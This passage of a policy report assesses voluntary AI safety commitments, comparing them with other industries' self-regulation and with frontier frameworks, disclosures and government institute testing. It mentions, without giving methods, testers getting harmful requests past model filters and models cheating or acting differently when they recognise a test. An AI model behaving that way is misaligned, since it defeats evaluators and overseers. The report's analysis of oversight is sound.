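That is a small change, but the letter carried no threat and cost very little. The health service also counts prescriptions routinely, so nobody had to rely on doctors' own accounts. The letters went only to high prescribers, which avoided telling other doctors that they were doing better than average and perhaps leading them to relax. Researchers, including a team at Public Health England, later tested different versions of such letters, and *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general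 practices* (Gold, Sallis and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of national randomised trials.

The letter is an example of "audit and feedback", which means measuring what professionals do and showing them how it compares with a target or with what their colleagues do. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published its latest review of the method, *Audit and feedback*, in March 2025, covering research up to June 2020. The review rates the quality of the evidence as moderate. It does not settle which features of feedback work best in which situations, and it notes that the effect may change when feedback comes with education or reminders.

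Many trials support the general method, but an AI institute could not expect to reproduce the letters' 3 per cent effect. Doctors also have professional reasons to care about antibiotic resistance, and prescribing a little less barely affects their income, whereas a developer asked to delay a release may lose a great deal.

### Scoring AI developers in public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index publicly compares AI companies on how much they disclose about their data, models and products. It scores developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses, on 100 indicators. Its creators wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they hoped to encourage developers to share more. The safety framework scores mentioned earlier instead rate the content of companies' policies.

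| Edition | Average score out of 100 | How it was done |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | Ten developers |
| 2024 | 58 | Fourteen developers, which supplied reports on their own practices |
| December 2025 | 40 | New indicators, and some companies scored for the first time |

Scores in the second edition rose in all three parts, which cover what goes into a model, the model itself and its use. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other interventions, improves transparency. The index may have helped, since a company that receives 100 specific questions can see what it has left out. But its effect is hard to isolate, because there was no comparison group of similar developers that the index left out, and other pressures were growing at the same time.

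The two editions also covered different companies and scored them differently. For the second, the researchers contacted 19 developers, and the average counted only the 14 that supplied reports. If the other five had scored 20 each, the average for all 19 would have been 48, so companies' choice of whether to take part could account for much of the rise.

The average score fell by 18 points in the 2025 edition, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) interprets as a loss of earlier progress. But the creators had warned from the start that they would adjust the indicators as the field changed. The new edition asked about topics such as how companies acquire data and monitor use, and it scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

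Newcomers alone are unlikely to explain the fall. If all 14 companies from 2024 had stayed in the index and still averaged 58, more than six new companies would have had to score zero to bring the average down to 40. The remaining explanations are that the questions became harder, that good performers dropped out or that companies disclosed less. Only a comparison of the same companies on the same questions can separate these explanations. An issuer that wants its scores to show a trend should keep a core of questions unchanged, even if it changes the others.

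The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index ranked in the middle. The index's creators think major companies want to avoid especially low rankings but have little reason to be highly transparent. A ranking like this puts pressure on the lowest-ranked company and very little on the others. It also has no fixed standard, so if every company discloses less, each can keep its rank.

### What separates the successes from the failures

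The cases differ in whether someone measures the outcome that matters, whether peers suffer for each other's failures, and whether staying in last place has negative consequences.

| Case | Measured outcome | Damage shared by peers | Price for staying last | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care and pollution | Yes, but the codes set no target | One reputation for the whole industry | None in practice | Members did no better, and perhaps worse |
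| Nuclear power | Ratings based on inspections | An accident at one plant threatens all | Dearer insurance, a regulator able to close plants | Large improvement, with no comparison group |
| Antibiotic letters | Prescriptions | Resistance, spread over everyone | None | A fall of about 3 per cent in a randomised trial |
| AI transparency scores | Disclosure, on changing questions | Little | Embarrassment | A rise and a fall, neither clearly due to the index |

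The letters show that measurement can be enough when the request is small. They worked with no penalty and hardly any shared damage, but they asked for a change that was easy for doctors to make. INPO asked utilities to change how they ran their plants, and at Peach Bottom it needed outside help to get the changes it wanted. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper agreements need more enforcement. Four cases are too few to show which of the three conditions matters most, especially since nuclear power meets all three.

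Responsible Care's association could have set emissions targets and ranked its members by emissions, since factories already had to report them to the government. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The later studies of certification add that it matters what the outsiders know, because auditors who can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing emissions may not know whether emissions fell.

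AI developers resemble chemical companies more than nuclear utilities in that they compete for customers. A serious accident with one company's model could hurt its rivals by bringing strict rules for all of them, but it could also help them by sending them that company's customers. Each developer has to guess which effect would be larger.

A shared reputation can also lead an industry to defend its image instead of reducing the harm it causes. King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen who share a stock of fish. Overfishing hurts the fishermen directly, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company only if the public finds out and objects. King later reported that Responsible Care had raised chemical firms' share prices by easing public concern about chemical production.

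## What did AI companies do with the commitments they signed?

American chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could check whether members of Responsible Care polluted less than other companies. Nobody collects comparable reports from AI developers, and most attempts to check their promises rely on what the companies choose to publish. The leading developers have signed three main documents: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House accord of September 2026.

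### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, because a thief could use these numbers to run a copy of the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study the risks AI poses to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

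Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the points. The whole team settled the rest.

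| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

These scores average 52.5 per cent, slightly less than the 53 to 54 per cent that Wang and colleagues report. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of them scored zero, and none got full marks. Their second-lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero.

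Seven of the 30 points were easy to earn. Four were for marking AI-generated audio and images, and companies that make no audio or image models got these automatically. Every signatory earned one for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and nearly all earned two more for publishing what their models can do and what customers should not use them for. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI each scored 11, earning these seven points but only four of the other 23.

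The hardest points to earn were for specific conduct. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model.

### What the scores leave open

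Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on weight security may have protected its weights without saying so. Secrecy doesn't fully excuse a zero, though, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of their protections. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse material.

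No one scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show what the commitments changed. Its automated search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, and companies had already done some of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had paid outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

The scores seem to reflect differences between the companies that existed before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 44. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against about 40 for the other companies. Membership helped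 some of them earn a point for sharing information on risks, but one point out of 30 cannot explain a gap that large. The Forum may also have helped its members comply by publishing reports on how to do it. Its members are also among the richest developers, with the most staff to do safety work and write about it.

The wording of the commitments made it easy for companies to claim they had complied. For example, they promised to reward people who report flaws. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that even a scheme excluding many flaws in the models themselves "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes like this, which did not reward people for showing that a model could be tricked into helping with something harmful.

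The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so it didn't cover new models that were slightly weaker. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not the commitments covered it, so a low score doesn't always mean that the company broke a promise.

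### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the French summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, listed twelve published frameworks in March 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, still counted twelve frameworks after a 2026 revision. It also names six signatories that had published none.

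| Position | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published one by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | 9 |
| Had published none at the latest count | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |
| In neither group | IBM, Samsung | 2 |

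Sixteen of these 20 companies signed in May 2024, and the other four joined later. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final version in August 2025, six months late.

Anthropic introduced the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the summit. By September 2024, another 13 companies had signalled that they would publish one by the deadline, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), and seven of them did.

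These dates give a rough upper limit on what the commitments achieved. If IBM and Samsung count as having no framework, uptake among the 20 signatories rose by 45 percentage points, from 15 per cent before the summit to 60 per cent afterwards. The commitments caused that whole rise only if none of the nine later companies would otherwise have published a framework. That is unlikely, because three leading rivals already had one and the European Union was drafting a code of practice that would ask for one. If Google DeepMind hurried its framework out because the summit was coming, the limit rises to 50 points.

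There is no good comparison group for judging whether signing changed what companies did, but five Chinese companies allow a small comparison. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. None of the five had published a safety framework, so signing made no visible difference among them. Most of the companies that did publish one were American and faced American critics, customers and legislators. The pledge may therefore have worked only where someone was likely to complain if a company didn't publish.

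Still, this is better evidence of an effect than anything from the 2023 commitments. Nine companies that had not published a framework did so within ten months of a summit where companies promised to publish them, and anyone could see which companies had not.

### What the twelve frameworks promise

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

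| What the framework should cover | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |

The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company could be expected to meet yet, so the gaps they found are more informative than the low totals. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The companies did better on setting out how they decide whether to develop or release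 a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on saying how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. They used words like "severe" without defining them. Companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The text also lets companies define thresholds by what a model can do, and some frameworks are more exact about that, so the low scores don't prove that nobody complied. But the 60 per cent uptake overstates how many kept this part of the promise.

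These scores also depend on judgement. SaferAI, whose researchers did the scoring, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Meta's framework scored a point higher than Google DeepMind's, but AI Lab Watch, a website that also scores what companies do in practice, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

There is even less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs and OpenAI as still doing so. The institute could not determine how much progress Google DeepMind and Meta had made. It based its judgement of Anthropic and xAI on the companies' own survey answers. Yet xAI had released its Grok 4 model that July without a model card, which reports a model's abilities and safety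 test results, although xAI promised in its framework to share such results.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and last-placed Mistral. Two of the three had signed the commitments at Seoul.

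### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over a broken Seoul promise concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 as its most capable model. The campaign group PauseAI set out the dates in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and reporting by TIME largely matches them:

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
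| 3 April | Explained that it had tested the model but would publish a model card only with the production version |
| 16 April | Published a short model card that did not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Published a longer card mentioning outside testers, but without naming them |
| 29 August | Named some of the testers after British parliamentarians complained |

Although Google called the model "experimental", it made the model available to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, within days of the release. Users had the model for more than a month before they could read the test findings in the longer model card, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

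Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google also appeared to have broken its 2023 promises to the White House by not publishing the report. Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Press reports said 60 parliamentarians had signed it, but the published version lists 63, including members of the devolved legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say for each model which governments and outside groups had tested it and when.

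Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It told TIME that it had shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it gave the model to the UK institute only after the public release.

Google has a reasonable defence on timing. The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, requires companies to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google says it did. The text sets no deadline for publishing the results, and it leaves companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI itself accused Google of breaking only the "spirit" of this promise.

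Google's position is weaker on the promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. For five months it would not say whether the British government's institute had tested its most capable model. Google could argue that the promise requires only a general description of its process, not a list of testers for each model, but that refusal is hard to call an explanation. Its eventual answer showed that the institute's tests could not have affected the decision to release the model.

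The letter probably prompted that disclosure, since Google had left Fortune's questions on the subject unanswered in April. Google's replies to the press did not address the requests for a timetable or a definition of deployment. The disclosure required little of Google, and there is no sign that the publicity changed how it releases models.

OpenAI and Meta also published safety information late or with little detail. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing it, and Google took just as long to publish its first model card. Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). PauseAI's British director said the group focused on Google partly because Google DeepMind is based in London.

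OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models outperformed it. This fits the Seoul commitments, which cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It also means OpenAI decides which of its models the commitments cover.

### Rewriting the frameworks

Several companies have loosened their frameworks since Seoul, where they promised to make such changes public and give their reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares successive versions:

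| Framework | What became weaker | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | The promise to have outsiders test its safeguards disappeared, and "would" often became "may" | No clear justification |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | Several danger thresholds became vaguer, and the company may now weigh how much risk it adds compared with competitors | No clear justification |
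| Anthropic, version 3, February 2026 | The company no longer promises to pause on its own | Extensive public reasons |

xAI's February draft framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. The timing is troubling, though it does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. Anyone who checked the company against the final framework would have found no thresholds to apply.

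Google DeepMind made smaller changes, and one of them expanded its framework. The old version counted a model as dangerous if it could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new one drops the example and refers to "historical rates". It also no longer names the three internal councils that helped oversee the process. But version 3 added harmful manipulation to the risks the company tracks, which made it the only one of the twelve frameworks to cover all four risk areas the assessment suggested.

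OpenAI also dropped a promise to run a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. It made the promise in an early version of its framework, where it admitted that its list of categories was almost certainly incomplete. The promise was missing from the version scored in 2025.

Anthropic gave up the most, because its promise to pause alone was the closest any company came to accepting the worst payoff in the release game described earlier, where a developer that delays by itself loses its customers to its rival. The previous version of its policy had already allowed for this problem by saying the company might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Meta's framework has a similar effect, because its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Under such clauses, each company's standard depends on what its rivals do, so one careless developer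 can lower everyone's. The Frontier Model Forum has defended flexibility of this kind, arguing that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

Anthropic followed the Seoul text when it revised its framework, because it explained the change. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks less but did not explain the changes as well. A company can therefore keep its Seoul promise on transparency while abandoning the substance of its framework. How serious any of these revisions is also depends on whether the company's practice changed along with the wording, which outsiders cannot see. In Zhu's wider count, three quarters of changes weakened or removed a commitment, which suggests that these cases were not unusual.

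Some changes went in a stricter direction. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, and OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before California's law on such frameworks took effect. Because the law was about to apply, that document is weak evidence of what voluntary promises can achieve.

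### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published a new set of promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier documents, did not. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, title it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explain that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

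The meeting followed a run of security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That hack led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Duball describes the accord as a four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies would adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and would give the staff in charge enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. The other points cover the outside audits and board reviews that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described.

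Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which originally had no dates. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, though Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns. Most of these promises have some counterpart in the frameworks the companies had already published, and the SaferAI scores give a rough idea of how much each would change:

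| Deadline | Promise | What the six companies' frameworks already contained |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only Nvidia's described teams with the authority to step in across the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Anthropic promised a roughly yearly outside review, and OpenAI promised outside checks of its security |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Companies often promised to develop controls, without specifying them in advance |
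| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Few concrete measures against losing control of a model |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check on compliance | OpenAI had a board safety committee, and the others had little or nothing of the kind |

None of these deadlines had passed when the White House published them, so none of the five promises was due yet in early December 2026. Some companies may already have met them, since frameworks do not record everything a company does. All six, for instance, employed people to work on safety long before the accord.

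The accord should be easier to evaluate than the 2023 commitments. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, it sets dates, and outsiders can compare what the companies do with frameworks written beforehand. OpenAI could meet the board deadline by convening an existing committee. At Google or Meta, a new independent committee would be a visible change, and the accord would be the obvious explanation. So if all six companies comply, counting six successes would overstate the accord's effect.

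The promise to hire auditors could matter most, because outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks have been rare. Its value depends on what the auditors examine. Under Anthropic's existing promise, reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. The chemical industry's auditors had a similar brief, and the studies of certification found no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. The accord's deadline is also only for hiring an auditor. The published schedule has no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could comply by signing a contract before the auditor had examined any models.

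## What have AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum changed?

Much of what the government institutes publish is advice on how to test AI models, which auditors of AI developers need to know. The institutes also test models themselves, by agreement with the companies that make them. There is much better evidence of change from their testing than from their advice.

### Advice on how to test a model

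The international principles of February 2026, which are pure guidance, cover eight areas, according to the AI Security Institute's summary. Evaluators should state a test's purpose, report their methods and uncertainty, and check their results, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did. They should describe each test separately and write main findings that a non-specialist can follow. They should also consider testing in several languages, because a model's safeguards may vary by language.

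The members left five questions open, and by July three national institutes had each published an answer to one of them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises all three. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they can but hold back material that could help someone build a weapon. France's institute recommends working out which decision a test will inform, then starting with tests that need few resources. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole product and not only the model inside it.

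NAAIMES, the network behind these principles, finished its first best-practice document in the same month. That document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for evaluators who test models they did not build. It covers existing tests that software can grade, often using a second AI model.

The network's advice is quite specific. If an evaluator keeps rewording the instructions until a model does well on a set of 100 questions, the final score partly measures how well the wording suits those questions. The network therefore recommends studying two to five of the questions by hand, adjusting the wording on another 70 to 80, and reporting results only for the remaining 20 to 30, which the evaluator should not have seen before. It also advises evaluators to compare the AI marker's grades with human judgements on a sample, run each question several times, and keep full records,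 including the exact version of the model. They should watch for models that cheat, for example by finding the answers online, and for models that behave differently because they recognise a test.

The American counterpart is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The network's document builds on this draft and still linked to it in July.

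| Text | Main audience | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus principles, February 2026 | Anyone who evaluates AI | All kinds of evaluation, in general terms | Five questions the members could not settle |
| Network's best-practice document, July 2026 | Outside evaluators | Choosing and running existing automated tests | Agents, attacks on safeguards, interpreting results |
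| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Technical staff at developers, users of AI and outside evaluators | Choosing, running, analysing and reporting automated tests | Other kinds of test, which NIST expects to cover later |

The clearest sign that anyone uses these texts is that the institutes' own network borrowed from NIST. The network does not ask evaluators to declare that they follow its document, so even those who follow it closely may not say so. A researcher could look for signs of use by scoring evaluation reports from before and after July 2026 on whether they estimate uncertainty, record the model's settings and describe how the evaluator checked the AI marker. Reports from the first few months after the document's publication would provide little evidence.

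Even a good score might not mean much. NIST based its draft partly on its experience testing models with leading American AI organisations, so the most capable evaluators probably already did much of what it recommends. The advice may matter more to newcomers, and the network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. Demand for their work is growing. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were doing more with outside evaluators, though questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence.

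Advice on methods can help with the science of evaluation because evaluators mostly gain from using comparable methods, as in the earlier example of two developers choosing a test format. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for access or fees may prefer settings that make the developer's model look better, and guidance cannot remove that incentive.

The institutes may spread their advice more effectively through software than through written guidance. Their network recommends ready-made testing programs such as Inspect, from the UK institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. These handle errors and keep logs, so an evaluator who picks one to save time will do some of the recommended record-keeping even without reading the guidance.

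The July document also leaves out tests of agents, AI systems that take actions on a computer by themselves, although many of its recommendations apply to them too. Agents had broken into real companies that summer. The members made agents a priority for their next round of guidance.

### Testing models by agreement

In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after their release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST said the institute planned, in return, to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

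The fullest accounts of this work are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025. The American body was then called CAISI.

| Company and tester | What the company handed over | What the testers found | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the US centre | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user | Two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session | Fixed the flaws within one business day |
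| OpenAI and the UK institute | Unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal rules on biological misuse | More than a dozen weaknesses, each in a detailed report | Repaired the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, retrained some detection systems |
| Anthropic and both institutes | Early versions of its filters, models with and without protection, internal documents | Several ways of getting harmful requests past the filters | Patched some weaknesses and redesigned the safeguards after one discovery |

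The testers had far more help than a real attacker would. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and Anthropic showed them how its filters scored each attempt. The UK institute began working with OpenAI in May 2025 and continued through two product launches, meeting about once a week. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again.

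The testing of ChatGPT Agent shows why a company might want this help. The American testers first thought that the product's other defences made the two flaws useless to an attacker. After further work, they combined the flaws with a weakness in the AI model to create an attack that succeeded about half the time. Developing the attack took people who understood both conventional hacking and AI. Anthropic adds that governments know more than companies about some national security threats.

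This is better evidence of an effect than any of the scores for safety frameworks. OpenAI fixed particular flaws by the day after it learned of them, so there is little doubt about what prompted the repairs. It is harder to say what would have happened without the institutes. OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws, so someone else might have found the same weaknesses later, perhaps after an attacker had used them.

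The accounts are also selective. The companies had reason to advertise their diligence, and the institutes their usefulness. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published the same day, welcomed the companies' posts, and two weeks later NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to them for the details. OpenAI wrote that "some" of the UK institute's reports led to each kind of fix, but not how many led to none. The accounts therefore can't be used to calculate how often companies act on what the institutes tell them.

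The British parliamentary committee quoted earlier pointed out that a company is free to ignore findings like these. Neither company reports that an institute advised against a release or that a test delayed one. The documented changes are repairs that made the companies' own products more secure, usually at modest cost. The private benefit in the compliance inequality could explain these repairs by itself, as it could explain the chemical industry's fall in accidents.

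The tests could be useful even when a company does not act on the results, because the UK institute also tests models to help governments understand the risks. A government that has seen the results is better able to write a law or warn hospitals and banks.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the federal government lead the evaluation of the most advanced systems and strengthen the American centre. This suggests that the company values this testing, but OpenAI also wants a single national regime for frontier safety, and a strong federal tester would make it easier to argue for one.

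### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum still had six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it was an "industry-supported non-profit". The companies it advises therefore also support it. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the White House accord that September, were not members.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes advice on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security and on safety frameworks. In early 2025, its briefs discussed how to set thresholds in safety frameworks and how to report tests for biological risks. Its members' experts help shape this work, which should make the advice practical but creates a risk that the Forum will recommend what its members already do.

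The Forum's most distinctive project is an agreement to share information, which all its members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways of getting round their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- worrying capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

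Defining what information rival companies could share took a year and involved their lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The update gives neither the number of items shared nor an example of a company fixing a flaw because of a rival's warning. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

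Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public collection of successful attacks on AI models would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish how many warnings its members exchanged in a year, what share led to a change, and how long the changes took. The two companies' accounts of the institutes' tests were more detailed than this without giving instructions for an attack.

A member can also benefit from other companies' warnings without contributing any of its own, and it may be especially reluctant to reveal a weakness in its own model to competitors. Sharing should be easier when the threat comes from outside the group, and the one reported example fits this. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese developers that train cheaper models on the three companies' model outputs, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a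 blog post relaying Bloomberg's reporting. If the post is right, members do share information through the Forum. But copying threatens their revenue, so the example doesn't show that they would share information when only public safety was at stake.

A better test would be whether members adopt each other's safeguards. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, developed a filter that detects conversations about misusing nuclear technology. Anthropic wrote in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it was already using the filter and would share its approach through the Forum as a blueprint for other developers. If Google or Meta now has a similar filter and got the idea from the Forum, that would be the kind of effect the Forum needs to show. The announcement shows only that Anthropic intended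 to share its approach.

The Forum seems to accept that goodwill alone may not get companies to share enough information. In a May 2026 brief, Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that clearer frameworks and protections were needed to encourage companies to share information responsibly. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with developers that aren't members. This matters because a weakness that all six members have fixed may still be present in other developers' models.

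### New names and new instructions

Since early 2025 the word "safety" has disappeared from the names of the UK institute, the American body and the international network.

| Body | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American body | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (by October 2026) |
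| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

The British government renamed its institute without needing Parliament's approval, and said it would focus on security and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, the first change extended the centre's mission beyond safety to American leadership in AI standards, according to an update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was also renamed, but kept its ten members. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that the new name reflected a "re-focus" on developing testing and evaluation methods. The UK became the network's coordinator.

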